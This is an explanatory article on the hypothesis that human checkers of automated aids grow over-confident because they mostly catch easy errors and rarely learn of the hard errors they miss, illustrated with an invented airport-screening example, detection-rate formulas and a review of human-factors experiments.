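# Over-confidence from catching easy automation errors

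## The claim and the terms it needs

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, alarm or answer, which the person may accept or override. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans, and chatbots that draft contracts. All of them make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. Over-confidence from catching easy automation errors is the hypothesis that this checking may leave people too sure that they can tell when to follow the aid and when to override it. This could happen because people catch an aid's obvious errors more often than its subtle ones, and seldom learn of the errors they missed.

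In an invented case, an officer at an airport checkpoint looks at X-ray images of bags, and a program draws a box around anything it classifies as a weapon. One morning it boxes a hair dryer, which the officer recognises at once. An hour later it misses a pistol whose outline is plain in the image, and she opens the bag and finds it. Later it misses a knife turned edge-on to the beam, which shows only as a thin line beside the frame of the suitcase. The officer misses it too, the bag goes to the aircraft, and nobody ever tells her. At the end of the shift she remembers two mistakes by the program, both of which she caught.

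Written out as steps, the hypothesis runs as follows.

1. The aid makes easy errors, which the operator is likely to notice, and hard errors, which the operator is likely to miss.
2. The operator catches mostly easy errors.
3. The missed errors stay unseen, because feedback is selective: it arrives for some decisions and never for others.
4. The operator's record, so far as she knows it, looks good.
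5. Her confidence in her own calibration, that is, in how well she can tell when to follow the aid, rises above what her detection rate warrants. The detection rate is the share of the aid's errors that she catches.
6. On hard cases she accepts or overrides the aid less accurately than she would with a truer view of herself.

These steps are claims of different kinds. Step 2 follows almost from the definition of an easy error, and fails only where hard errors greatly outnumber easy ones. Step 3 depends on the workplace. It holds at the checkpoint but not in a job where workers learn of every mistake within the hour. In step 5, arithmetic partly determines how far confidence could exceed the detection rate, but whether it does is a psychological question, and the chain could break there. The officer may know that she gets no feedback on bags once they are on an aircraft, and discount her record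 accordingly. The chain could also break at step 6, if her procedures leave her no room to act on what she believes. Researchers have tested single links of the chain, but no known experiment follows the same people through all of it, so the chain as a whole remains a conjecture.

### Trust, self-confidence and confidence in one's own calibration

Step 5 is not about trust, although much of the research on automation measures it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that set much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output, whether or not the output is right. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and still lack the time to engage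 it. Lee and See also say that writers should distinguish trust from other influences on behaviour, including the operator's self-confidence.

Self-confidence in that literature usually means confidence in doing the task unaided. For the checkpoint officer, it is her belief about how many weapons she would find with the program switched off. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, separates two situations. When the aid is always present, trust, the aid's accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience with the aid all affect how much people depend on it. When people choose whether to switch the aid on, a small body of research suggests that their choice depends on trust and self-confidence in combination, and little on accuracy or difficulty. Neither set of factors includes people's beliefs about their own skill at telling good output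 from bad.

That belief is confidence in one's own calibration, and it can change independently of the other two. The officer may think that the program is mediocre and that she screens poorly without it, yet be certain she knows which of its boxes to ignore. When she dismisses the box around the hair dryer, her trust in the program probably falls a little, but according to the hypothesis, her confidence in her own calibration rises. A researcher who measured only trust would record the fall and might conclude that she had become more careful.

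One recent survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), comes close to measuring all three. It collected 936 examples of work with generative AI from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, it asked how confident the worker was in doing the task without the AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in evaluating the AI's output. Workers reported critical thinking less often when they were highly confident in the AI, and more often when they were highly confident in themselves or in their evaluation, though the result for evaluation only just reached statistical significance. This is a reason to keep the three separate, but it isn't evidence of over-confidence, because the researchers had no independent measure of whether the workers' evaluations were right. Confidence in evaluating output is also slightly different from the belief in step 5,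 because a person may be able to evaluate any given answer, given time, and still be bad at knowing which answers need the time.

People can also become over-confident in their own judgement for reasons other than having caught errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on self-assessment under AI assistance, describes one. People who read a long, fluent explanation find it hard to tell whether they have understood it or merely read it, and may come away with a higher opinion of both their own understanding and the AI. Evidence that chatbot users are over-confident is therefore not enough to show that catching errors made them so.

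### Two meanings of "easy error"

An "easy" error can mean one the operator is likely to notice or one on a task that people find easy. The hypothesis uses the first meaning, because the officer's record consists of the errors she notices. Experimenters often vary the difficulty of the task instead, because they can grade the difficulty of an image in advance, whereas noticing depends on the operator and what she is doing at the time.

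An error on an easy task is usually easy to notice. The unmarked pistol was an error on an easy image, and the officer saw it. But suppose that by the afternoon she is in the habit of looking closely only at bags the program has marked with a box, and the program misses another pistol as plain as the morning's. The task is still easy, because any officer who looked at the image would see the weapon, but the error is hard for her to notice because she doesn't look closely. An error on a hard task can also be easy to notice. Few people can multiply two seven-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone will reject a calculator's answer that has only four digits.

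So an experiment in which an aid fails on easy tasks is relevant to step 2 only if the participants noticed the failures, and the experimenters have to report that separately.

### Calibrated reliance, misuse and disuse

Calibrated reliance means following the aid where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. The phrase resembles Lee and See's calibrated trust, which is a match between a person's trust and the automation's real capability. To this they add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely it tracks particular functions of the automation or particular moments. If a program is right nine times in ten and an officer believes that it is, her trust is well calibrated on average. But if she expects the same accuracy for a knife seen edge-on as for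 a pistol lying flat, her trust has poor resolution, and her reliance will go wrong on the hard images.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for the two errors in using automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can appear as a failure to monitor the automation or as a biased decision. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

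False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose the program boxes 90% of weapons and 5% of harmless bags, and one bag in a thousand contains a weapon. Among 10,000 bags, it boxes nine of the ten weapons and about 500 harmless bags, so fewer than one box in fifty is right. The usual worry is that people stop heeding such an alarm. Under the present hypothesis, it could also make the officer over-confident, because if most of those 500 boxes are as obviously wrong as the one around the hair dryer, the officer makes dozens of successful overrides for every real weapon.

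The same over-confidence can lead to misuse in one person and disuse in another, depending on what the operator does by default. An officer who goes along with the program unless something strikes her as wrong will pass the edge-on knife it missed, because she assumes she would have noticed a problem. Her colleague makes up his own mind first and treats the program as a second opinion. When it correctly boxes a weapon that he takes for an umbrella handle, he remembers all the boxes he has rightly dismissed and clears the bag. Both officers err on hard cases because they overrate their ability to tell whether the program is right.

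*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces both failures to three sources: the operator does not realise that there is a choice, misjudges how well the aid or the manual alternative will do, or knowingly picks the worse option. Over-confidence from catching easy errors belongs with the misjudgements, which can favour either the aid or the manual alternative. There is some evidence that it can favour the manual alternative, the less expected direction. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice that they should have taken. However, they overrated their competence at the task, not their ability to judge the advice.

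Although the hypothesis permits both outcomes, it predicts that people whose confidence exceeds their detection rate will accept and override less accurately on hard cases. A change in total reliance can't test this prediction, because extra misuse and extra disuse can cancel out, so researchers have to count the two errors separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, does so. The teams failed to take up correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure, which measures over-reliance, leaves out people who started out wrong and then accepted a wrong answer, as happened with the edge-on knife, so it can be low even when people miss many hard errors.

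The two mistakes also differ in how much they hurt performance. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* reports an experiment in which people worked alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They tended to give the aid too little weight. This hardly mattered with the 60% aid, since an ideal user would also have given it little weight. But the more reliable the aid was, the further people fell short of what they could have achieved with it. So if over-confidence leads people to override an aid, it does the most damage when the aid is most reliable.

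### Describing how people detect errors

Signal detection theory is a framework for decisions under uncertain evidence that names the possible outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) applies it to people who check AI output, treating a system error as the signal they have to detect. This gives four cases for the officer.

| | She overrides the program | She accepts its output |
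|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong | Hit | Miss (misuse) |
| The program is right | False alarm (disuse) | Correct rejection |

The same words also describe the program's own performance, with a weapon as the signal, so a false alarm has to be identified as the program's or the person's. The program made a false alarm when it boxed the hair dryer, and the colleague made one when he dismissed a correct box.

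The detection rate is the officer's hit rate, and it is not enough to judge her by. Someone who overrode everything would have a detection rate of 100%. The theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong output from right, from the decision criterion, which is how much evidence of an error the person wants before acting on it. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate, and Z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, the usual formulas are

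d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)] for the criterion.

An officer who catches 80% of the program's errors and wrongly overrides 20% of its correct outputs has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.68 and a criterion (c) of 0. Another officer, who catches 50% and wrongly overrides 5%, has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. She can tell good output from bad about as well as the first officer, but she demands more evidence before she steps in. For either officer, hard errors are those on which d′ is low. Over-confidence may shift a person's criterion without changing what she is able to see. It may also persuade her to stop looking sooner, which lowers her sensitivity as well.

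A shift in the criterion is easy to miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than in the unaided group. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no different. The signal in this experiment was the theme, not an error by the AI, and Benk and Miller did not measure anyone's confidence in their own calibration. The experiment therefore bears on how people decide but does not test step 5.

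Noticing an error is also only the first step in dealing with it. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) reviews research on what happens when automation fails and divides the work into detecting the error, understanding it and correcting it. People usually fail to detect a hard error, but even after detecting an easy one they can misunderstand it or correct it wrongly. The officer who catches the box around the hair dryer may decide that the program confuses hair dryers with guns, and adopt a rule for when to ignore it. That rule explains the error she saw but doesn't help her with a knife turned edge-on, and it may make her more confident.

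## How catching mostly easy errors distorts self-assessment

An example shows how far the officer's record could mislead her. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Sixty of these errors are easy, and she catches 95% of them. The other 40 are hard, and she catches 20%. She therefore catches 57 easy errors and 8 hard ones and misses 35, so her true detection rate is 65%.

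She knows about all 65 catches, and nearly nine in ten of them are easy. She learns of a miss only if it comes to light later, for instance when a guard at the destination finds the knife. If that happens to one missed error in ten, she hears of 3.5 misses on average. Her apparent detection rate is then 65 out of 68.5 known errors, or 95%. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any aid whose missed errors rarely come to light.

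### A formula for the apparent detection rate

Let D be the true detection rate and s the share of missed errors that later come to light. For each error the aid makes, the operator catches D on average and later hears of s(1 − D). Her apparent detection rate, A, is therefore

A = D / [D + s(1 − D)].

D is a weighted average of the detection rates for easy and hard errors. If q is the share of the aid's errors that are easy, then D = q × (detection rate for easy errors) + (1 − q) × (detection rate for hard errors). In the example, D = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65.

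Now suppose the developer improves the program so that only 10 easy errors remain, along with the same 40 hard ones. The officer is as good as before at spotting each kind, so on average she catches 9.5 of the easy errors and 8 of the hard ones. That is 17.5 out of 50, so her true detection rate has fallen to 35%. The program's error rate has halved, from 10% to 5%, but the share of wrong outputs among those she accepts has fallen only from 3.7% (35 of 935) to 3.3% (32.5 of 982.5), because she would have caught nearly all the errors that the developer removed.

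Her apparent catch rate also falls, but only to 84%, so it now exceeds her true rate by 49 points instead of 30. She may not notice even that decline, because she hears of about as many misses as before (3.25 instead of 3.5) and can correctly attribute the drop in catches to the better program.

| Share of missed errors that come to light | Apparent rate with the original aid (true rate 65%) | Apparent rate with the improved aid (true rate 35%) |
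|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One in ten | 95% | 84% |
| One in four | 88% | 68% |
| Half | 79% | 52% |
| All | 65% | 35% |

The formula does not distinguish easy errors from hard ones. If every error had a 65% chance of being caught, the apparent rate would still be 95%, so selective feedback alone can inflate the overall rate. The inflation is much larger for hard errors. Of the easy errors, the officer catches 57 and hears of 0.3 of the 3 she missed, which gives an apparent rate of 99.5% against a true rate of 95%. Of the hard errors, she catches 8 and hears of 3.2 of the 32 she missed, which gives 71% against a true rate of 20%. She may not sort her record by type, and if she applies her overall figure of 95% to hard errors, she overestimates her catch rate on them by 75 percentage points.

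The same missing information hardly affects her opinion of the program. She knows of 68.5 errors in 1,000 recommendations, so she would put its accuracy at 93% when it is 90%. The 31.5 errors she never hears of are nearly a third of the program's 100 errors but only about 3% of its recommendations.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the officer never rejects correct advice. Suppose she wrongly overrides 2% of the 900 correct recommendations (18 of them). If nobody corrects her, she counts these as catches, and her apparent detection rate rises to 96% (83 of 86.5). If she finds out, she learns that 18 of her 83 overrides were mistakes, which might make her less confident. An officer who opens the bag finds out immediately, but a radiologist who dismisses a mark on a scan may not learn for years whether that was a mistake.

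*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for joint accuracy that allows for rejected correct advice. It applies to a person who forms an answer before seeing the aid's. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the aid's. Let a be the share of correct advice that the person takes after starting out wrong, and b the share of wrong advice taken after starting out right. Then

joint accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − h)ma.

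Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and uses an aid that is right 90% of the time. If the person accepts 80% of the correct advice that would help and 40% of the wrong advice that would mislead, the pair is right 88.8% of the time. Someone could therefore badly misjudge their ability to tell good advice from bad and still be only about a point less accurate than the aid alone. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a similar result by comparing advice-taking with a scheme that collects human and AI judgements independently and then combines them. When the AI was more accurate than the person, people who accepted its advice freely could beat that scheme even if they were poor at telling good advice from bad. Good average results therefore do not show that an operator knows when to override the aid.

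Both detection rates are also fixed in the model. If the officer looks less carefully once errors become rare, both rates fall, and her true rate with the improved program drops below 35%. Finally, missed easy errors and missed hard errors are equally likely to be discovered in the model. If missed hard errors were never discovered, her record on hard errors would be 8 catches out of 8.

The officer can't check this herself, because the 35 errors she missed look to her like correct recommendations. Her employer would need to plant known errors or have a second person review the same bags.

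### Learning from selective feedback

The formula gives the rate in the officer's record. Whether she believes that rate depends on how people learn from incomplete results. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) tried to explain why people have great confidence in their judgement when research had shown that experts and laypeople often judge poorly. They proposed that people judge in order to act and later use the outcome of the action to evaluate the judgement. People also have difficulty searching for information that could prove them wrong. Their model of confidence includes the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback.

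In the running example, positive feedback outnumbers negative by nearly 19 to one. One missed pistol that reaches the newspapers could offset this imbalance, since it may affect the officer more than dozens of hair dryers, but an undiscovered miss has no such effect. Einhorn and Hogarth's later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), compares the neglect of contrary evidence to figure and ground in perception, where some things stand out and others stay in the background. A catch stands out because the officer stops the belt, opens the bag and finds something, while a miss stays in the background because the bag goes past like any other.

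Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, give a more general account. They distinguish the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. One of their examples is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never sees how the rejected ones would have performed. The officer is in the same position, because the errors she misses are left out of the sample she learns from.

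The improved program adds a second mismatch. The officer judged her ability to catch errors when 60% of them were easy, and she still relies on that judgment now that 20% are. The personnel manager has a similar problem when a local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying, but nobody tells the manager. Hogarth and colleagues note that larger samples may not help when the mismatch is systematic. Ten years at the checkpoint would give the officer a more precise estimate of the apparent rate without bringing her closer to the true one.

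Gruning and Krueger also suggest why people might treat such a sample as complete. Assuming that the two settings match takes little mental effort, and even people who know that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. They link the habit of treating wicked environments as kind to the illusion of validity, the long-standing term for unwarranted confidence in one's own judgement.

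However, selective feedback does not always harm decisions. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse afterwards. When they had not seen an outcome, they filled it in from general knowledge of the task. Three further experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), supported the idea that people remember a case without feedback as having had the outcome they think most likely.

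When the officer accepts a recommendation, it is most likely right. If she assumes this whenever she gets no feedback, she is correct for 900 of the 935 recommendations she accepted, so her decisions may hardly suffer. But the assumption distorts her view of her own skill, because she remembers each undiscovered miss as a success. On this account, she counts the unseen cases in her favour rather than ignoring them. That could make her over-confidence worse than the formula implies, but this conclusion extrapolates from experiments about decisions and memory to people's beliefs about their own skill.

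*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* reports an experiment that compared confidence under partial and fuller feedback. Eighteen people learned by trial and error which options were better. When they chose between possible gains and saw only the result of the option they picked, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points. When they also saw the result of the option they rejected, the gap was 2.5 points. But with partial feedback about possible losses, the gap was only 1.6 points, so over-confidence did not always accompany incomplete feedback. Unlike the officer, the participants also saw the result of every choice they made.

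In another experiment, people judged which of two texts was written by a person and which by an AI, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports almost the same average confidence with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). But the people without feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and at the highest confidence level they were right less than half the time. With feedback, high confidence was justified. A lack of feedback can therefore leave people about as confident overall but less able to tell which of their judgements are right. For the officer, this would mean being most confident about the bags they misjudge. However, these participants received either feedback or none, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people learn only of their successes.

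### How people update their estimate of an aid

Researchers know more about how people learn the reliability of an aid than about how people learn their own. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. For each ship, the student chose one of six types, rated their confidence, saw the adviser's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer along with the student's and the adviser's answers, and the student estimated how likely the adviser was to be right about the next ship. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning, in some conditions between 95% and 55%.

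The students' estimates moved towards the adviser's true accuracy but lagged behind it, and did not fully reach it in the time available. The most recent result had a large effect. When researchers later fitted seven learning models to the estimates of 240 participants, the best overall was a version of the delta rule, under which people correct their estimate by a fraction of their latest prediction error:

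new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

Here the outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The version that came first in seven of the eight experimental conditions runs a slow learner and a fast learner side by side. It uses the slow estimate until the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, then switches to the fast one, as a person might if they suspected that the adviser had changed. But individuals differed considerably, and in every condition a model with no learning fitted some people best.

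These students saw every outcome, so their feedback was not selective. The adviser's errors did not depend on the ships' features, so the design did not divide them into easy and hard ones. The experiments also measured beliefs about the adviser. They therefore do not test the hypothesis, but they suggest what might happen if people learned about themselves in the same way.

Suppose the officer updates her estimate of her own detection rate by the delta rule with α = 0.1. If she learns of a miss when the estimate is 99%, it drops to 89%. By the time she hears of another miss, about 18 catches later, it has climbed back to 98%. If she heard of every miss, more than a third of her results would be misses and her estimate would hover around 65%. Responding strongly to recent events therefore makes a discovered miss alarming for a while, but does not correct her estimate for long.

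It is not known whether people learn about themselves this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. Participants could not see into the data-generating process (DGP) and received no explicit feedback. The paper leaves to future work whether people who get feedback would learn the AI's reliability, learn their own, or keep using the same rules of thumb.

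### The hard–easy effect

People can overrate themselves on hard cases even without selective feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and how likely their answers were to be right. Only 53% of the answers were right, little better than guessing. Across a series of such experiments, people who were right about half the time were 65% to 70% confident. On easy questions this over-confidence tends to shrink or turn into under-confidence, which is called the hard–easy effect.

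Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things that researchers had called over-confidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing that one is better than others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Step 5 of the hypothesis concerns the first. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them for accurate estimates of their scores. On easy quizzes, people scored 8.86 on average and estimated 8.64. On medium quizzes, the average estimate (5.93) nearly matched the average score (5.92). On hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average and estimated 1.50.

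Their explanation is that people start with an expectation and adjust it according to how the quiz went. They have only an imperfect sense of how it went, so they sensibly keep some of the original expectation:

estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression of the score,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less trustworthy. If the quiz is harder than people expected, the prior pulls their estimate up, and if it is easier, the prior pulls it down. The effect doesn't need selective feedback. The participants saw the correct answers and their scores after every quiz, and over six blocks of quizzes the errors in their estimates showed no steady trend.

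This explanation alone would make the officer only slightly over-confident. If she expects to catch 60% of errors of any kind and gives that expectation a weight of one fifth, she will estimate her rate at 88% for easy errors, where it is 95%, and at 28% for hard ones, where it is 20%. With the original program, she will estimate her overall rate at 64%, which is almost exactly right. With the improved program, she will estimate it at 40%, when it is 35%. This explanation therefore can't fully account for the 30-point and 49-point gaps in the running example.

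Moore and Healy assume that people's impressions of their scores are right on average. This is plausible for a quiz, because someone who guesses the name of a river knows that there was a question and that they guessed. But the officer who accepts a recommendation and misses a hidden knife doesn't know there was anything to find. Her impression of her performance on hard errors comes from the few she caught or heard about, so it is biased upwards before any expectation affects it.

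### Is the hard–easy effect a statistical artefact?

Some researchers have argued that the hard–easy effect arises at least partly from random noise. Moore and Healy cite Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) and Pfeifer (1994) for this explanation. Noise can produce the effect even if a person's thinking is unbiased. Suppose an officer catches 20% of hard errors, and a random slip moves her estimate up or down by 30 points. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, it becomes either 50% or 0%, which averages 25% and looks like over-confidence. If she catches 95% of easy errors, the same slip produces either 100% or 65%, which averages 82.5% and looks like under-confidence.

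A related mistake is to judge over-confidence separately for right and wrong answers. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases each and rated their confidence. On a scale where 1 is complete certainty, their confidence was too high by 0.53 on the cases they got wrong and too low by 0.30 on those they got right. The residents got 42% of the cases right. A resident with that accuracy who stated 42% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet would be 0.42 too high on the wrong cases and 0.58 too low on the right ones. The average over all cases, which was 0.18 too high, is better evidence that the residents were over-confident.

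Another objection, from Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), is that over-confidence appears because experimenters select unrepresentative questions, when they should draw them at random from a familiar class. Moore and Healy agree that over-confidence declines when researchers do this, but they explain the decline differently. They argue that a random draw includes some very simple questions, on which people underestimate themselves, and that people judge their own performance better in a familiar domain.

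They also accept that people's estimates of themselves are noisy. They add the prior expectation, which predicts the same pattern even for quantities with no lower or upper limit, such as profits, where the truncation in the officer's example cannot occur. In their experiment, though, the average score on the hard quizzes was so close to zero that many participants had almost no room to underestimate themselves. Some of the overestimation may therefore come from the scale's lower limit.

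It also matters whether the noise is in the officer's questionnaire answers or in her beliefs. If she judges her detection rate accurately but slips when filling in the questionnaire, her work is unaffected and her apparent over-confidence is an artefact of measurement. If the noise is in her belief, she really does expect to catch more hard errors than she will, and a statistical explanation for that belief does not make travellers any safer. Measurements of confidence alone cannot always separate these cases, which is one reason researchers also need to record what people accept and override.

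### Allowing for unseen misses

An operator with selective feedback won't necessarily become over-confident. If the officer knows that one miss in ten comes to light and has heard of three or four, she can infer that she missed about 35 errors and, with her 65 catches, work out the correct detection rate. But she probably doesn't know what share comes to light. If she thinks it could be anything from 5% to 50%, then with 3.5 known misses she could have missed between 7 and 70 errors in total. Her detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 90%, so it is reasonable for her to be unsure of her ability.

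Chance makes the inference even harder. Even if one miss in ten comes to light on average, about one in forty officers with 35 misses each would hear of none. Colleagues might well ask such an officer for advice because of her spotless record.

The mechanism therefore works only if people neglect what they have not observed, or make assumptions about it that are too favourable. Research on other decisions suggests that they sometimes do. Hogarth and colleagues cite work showing that investors judge a mutual fund by the company's more successful funds and ignore the others. They also describe experiments in which people experienced simulated outcomes that fairly represented the risks, and then gave quite accurate and confident answers to problems that usually produce errors. This suggests that unrepresentative samples cause much of the error, since people could reason well from a better one.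 But the possibility of a missed weapon is harder for a security officer to overlook than a fund that somebody else closed is for an investor, since the officer's training presumably mentions missed weapons.

Over-confidence can also arise within a single decision. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people rely more on evidence for their chosen answer than on evidence against it, because they either search memory selectively or review the evidence selectively after deciding. An officer who did this would be too sure of her decision about each bag even before she had any record of catches.

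An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by keeping the aid's errors the same and varying the share of their misses that participants are told about. If selective feedback is responsible, people's estimates of their own detection rate should fall towards the truth as that share rises, and fall furthest for hard errors. If people merely favour the answer they have already chosen, they should be over-confident from the first decision, regardless of later feedback. If their estimates are only noisy around a sensible expectation, they should underestimate how many easy errors they catch, which selective feedback would not cause.

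## Experiments on how people respond to easy and hard automation errors

Most experiments on this subject vary which errors the aid makes, not how much people learn about their own errors. Typically, one group works with an aid that fails on tasks people could have done without it, and another works with an aid that fails on tasks people find hard. The researchers then compare how much each group trusts and uses the aid. This shows how easy errors affect people's opinion of the aid, but not their opinion of themselves unless the researchers also ask about that.

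### An aid that missed easy targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two studies in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials, where people could readily find the target without help, or on difficult ones. In the second, the aid either missed targets or raised false alarms, and it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy trials.

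In both studies, people whose aid made easy errors trusted it less than people whose aid made only difficult errors. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

People's disagreement with the aid on difficult trials matters most for the hypothesis. In the first study, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, so people rejected its advice where it was most useful. The checkpoint officer would do the same if she saw the program miss an easily visible pistol and then overruled it about a knife turned edge-on. Rejecting the aid's advice in this way is disuse. It also fits what Lee and See call poor resolution, because people applied what they learned on easy trials to difficult ones, where the aid performed differently.

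People who had seen easy errors also lowered their decision criterion and performed worse overall. The signal in these studies is a target, not an error by the aid, so a lower criterion means that people reported a target on less evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and half the images contain a target. With a criterion (c) of 0, they find 77% of the targets and wrongly report one in 23% of the empty images. If c falls to −0.5, they find 89% of the targets but report one in 40% of the empty images, and overall accuracy drops from 77% to 75%. If only one image in ten contains a target, the same shift lowers accuracy from 77% to 63%.

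Madhavan and colleagues found similar effects for misses and false alarms, which suggests that people discounted the aid in general instead of correcting for its particular mistakes. A lower criterion makes sense after the aid misses targets, because its silence is then weaker evidence that nothing is there, but the same reasoning would lead people to demand more evidence after false alarms.

Lower trust in the aid is enough to explain these results. A person might reason that an aid that can't find an obvious target can't find a faint one either, and ignore it without becoming more confident in their own ability. But people would also disagree with the aid more if they became more confident in themselves, or if they believed they could tell when the aid is wrong (step 5 of the hypothesis). Counting disagreements can't distinguish between these explanations.

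Later authors have nevertheless cited the 2006 studies as evidence about self-confidence. For example, a 2023 paper on mine detection cites them for the claim that catching blatant mistakes lowers trust and strengthens the operator's self-confidence. In their own summary, Madhavan and colleagues report results on trust, disagreement, the decision criterion and performance, but do not mention any change in self-confidence. They recommend telling operators specifically what the automation can and cannot do, so that operators can better compare its accuracy with their own abilities. That advice suggests they saw the comparison between person and aid as part of the problem, but it does not show how people made that comparison.

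### Mines that the aid missed

The 2023 paper did measure self-confidence. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada asked 50 people from a pool of psychology students to look for underwater mines in 340 sonar images. Participants first marked a mine or answered that there was none. They then saw advice from an automated aid and from a human teammate, and gave a final answer. The teammate was really a member of the research team, and the computer generated the advice in advance.

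The aid gave wrong advice on 30.6% of the images in both groups, but the mix of errors differed. For one group, it raised false alarms on 25% of the images and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other, these rates were reversed. The teammate was right 73% of the time, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Participants practised on 50 images with feedback but got no immediate feedback in the main part of the experiment. At the start and after each of three blocks of images, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the aid and the teammate and about their own ability to find mines.

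Participants' trust in the aid fell as the experiment went on, with no significant difference between the groups. Their self-confidence rose steadily in the group whose aid mostly missed mines, but did not change significantly in the group whose aid mostly raised false alarms. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The researchers suggest that participants found mines the aid had missed and credited their own ability, but they did not ask participants why their confidence had changed. If this interpretation is right, the experiment is some of the most direct evidence that finding an aid's errors makes people more sure of themselves.

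It also suggests that some errors give people no chance to feel successful. Across 340 images, the aid missed about 85 mines for one group and wrongly marked about 85 images for the other. Participants could catch an error by finding a missed mine or rejecting a wrong mark, but sonar images are cluttered, and the researchers suggest that participants may have taken the false alarms for real mines. If so, those false alarms were hard errors, unlike the box around the hair dryer.

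Agreement with the teammate could also have raised participants' self-confidence, even if finding a mine would not have done so by itself. The teammate sometimes marked mines that the aid had missed, and a participant who had marked the same spot would have seen the teammate agree. Trust in the teammate was higher in the group whose aid mostly missed mines, though only just significantly (p = 0.049).

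The rise in confidence may also have been justified, since some participants may have become better at reading sonar images and noticed that they had. The paper does not compare participants' confidence with their accuracy, because the researchers planned to publish the performance results separately. However, participants received no feedback, so someone who marked a rock that the aid had correctly ignored could have counted that as a success too.

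The questionnaire also asked about finding mines, not about knowing when to follow the aid, so the experiment does not test step 5 directly.

### Noticing errors and estimating accuracy

People can blame an aid for an error, or credit themselves with catching it, only if they notice it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects people's estimates of an aid's accuracy in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* Their 225 participants saw short sentences that an invented classifier had labelled as being about either a laptop or a jacket. A sentence about wanting pockets and a hood was easy to label, but one about buying something new and cheap was impossible because either label was plausible. A separate group of 54 people had helped identify which sentences were easy, difficult or impossible.

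Three of the classifiers were each 73% accurate but made their mistakes on different kinds of sentence. There were equal numbers of each kind, so a classifier that erred only on easy sentences mislabelled about four in five of them. Afterwards, participants estimated the accuracy of the classifier they had seen. They gave higher estimates when its mistakes had been on harder sentences.

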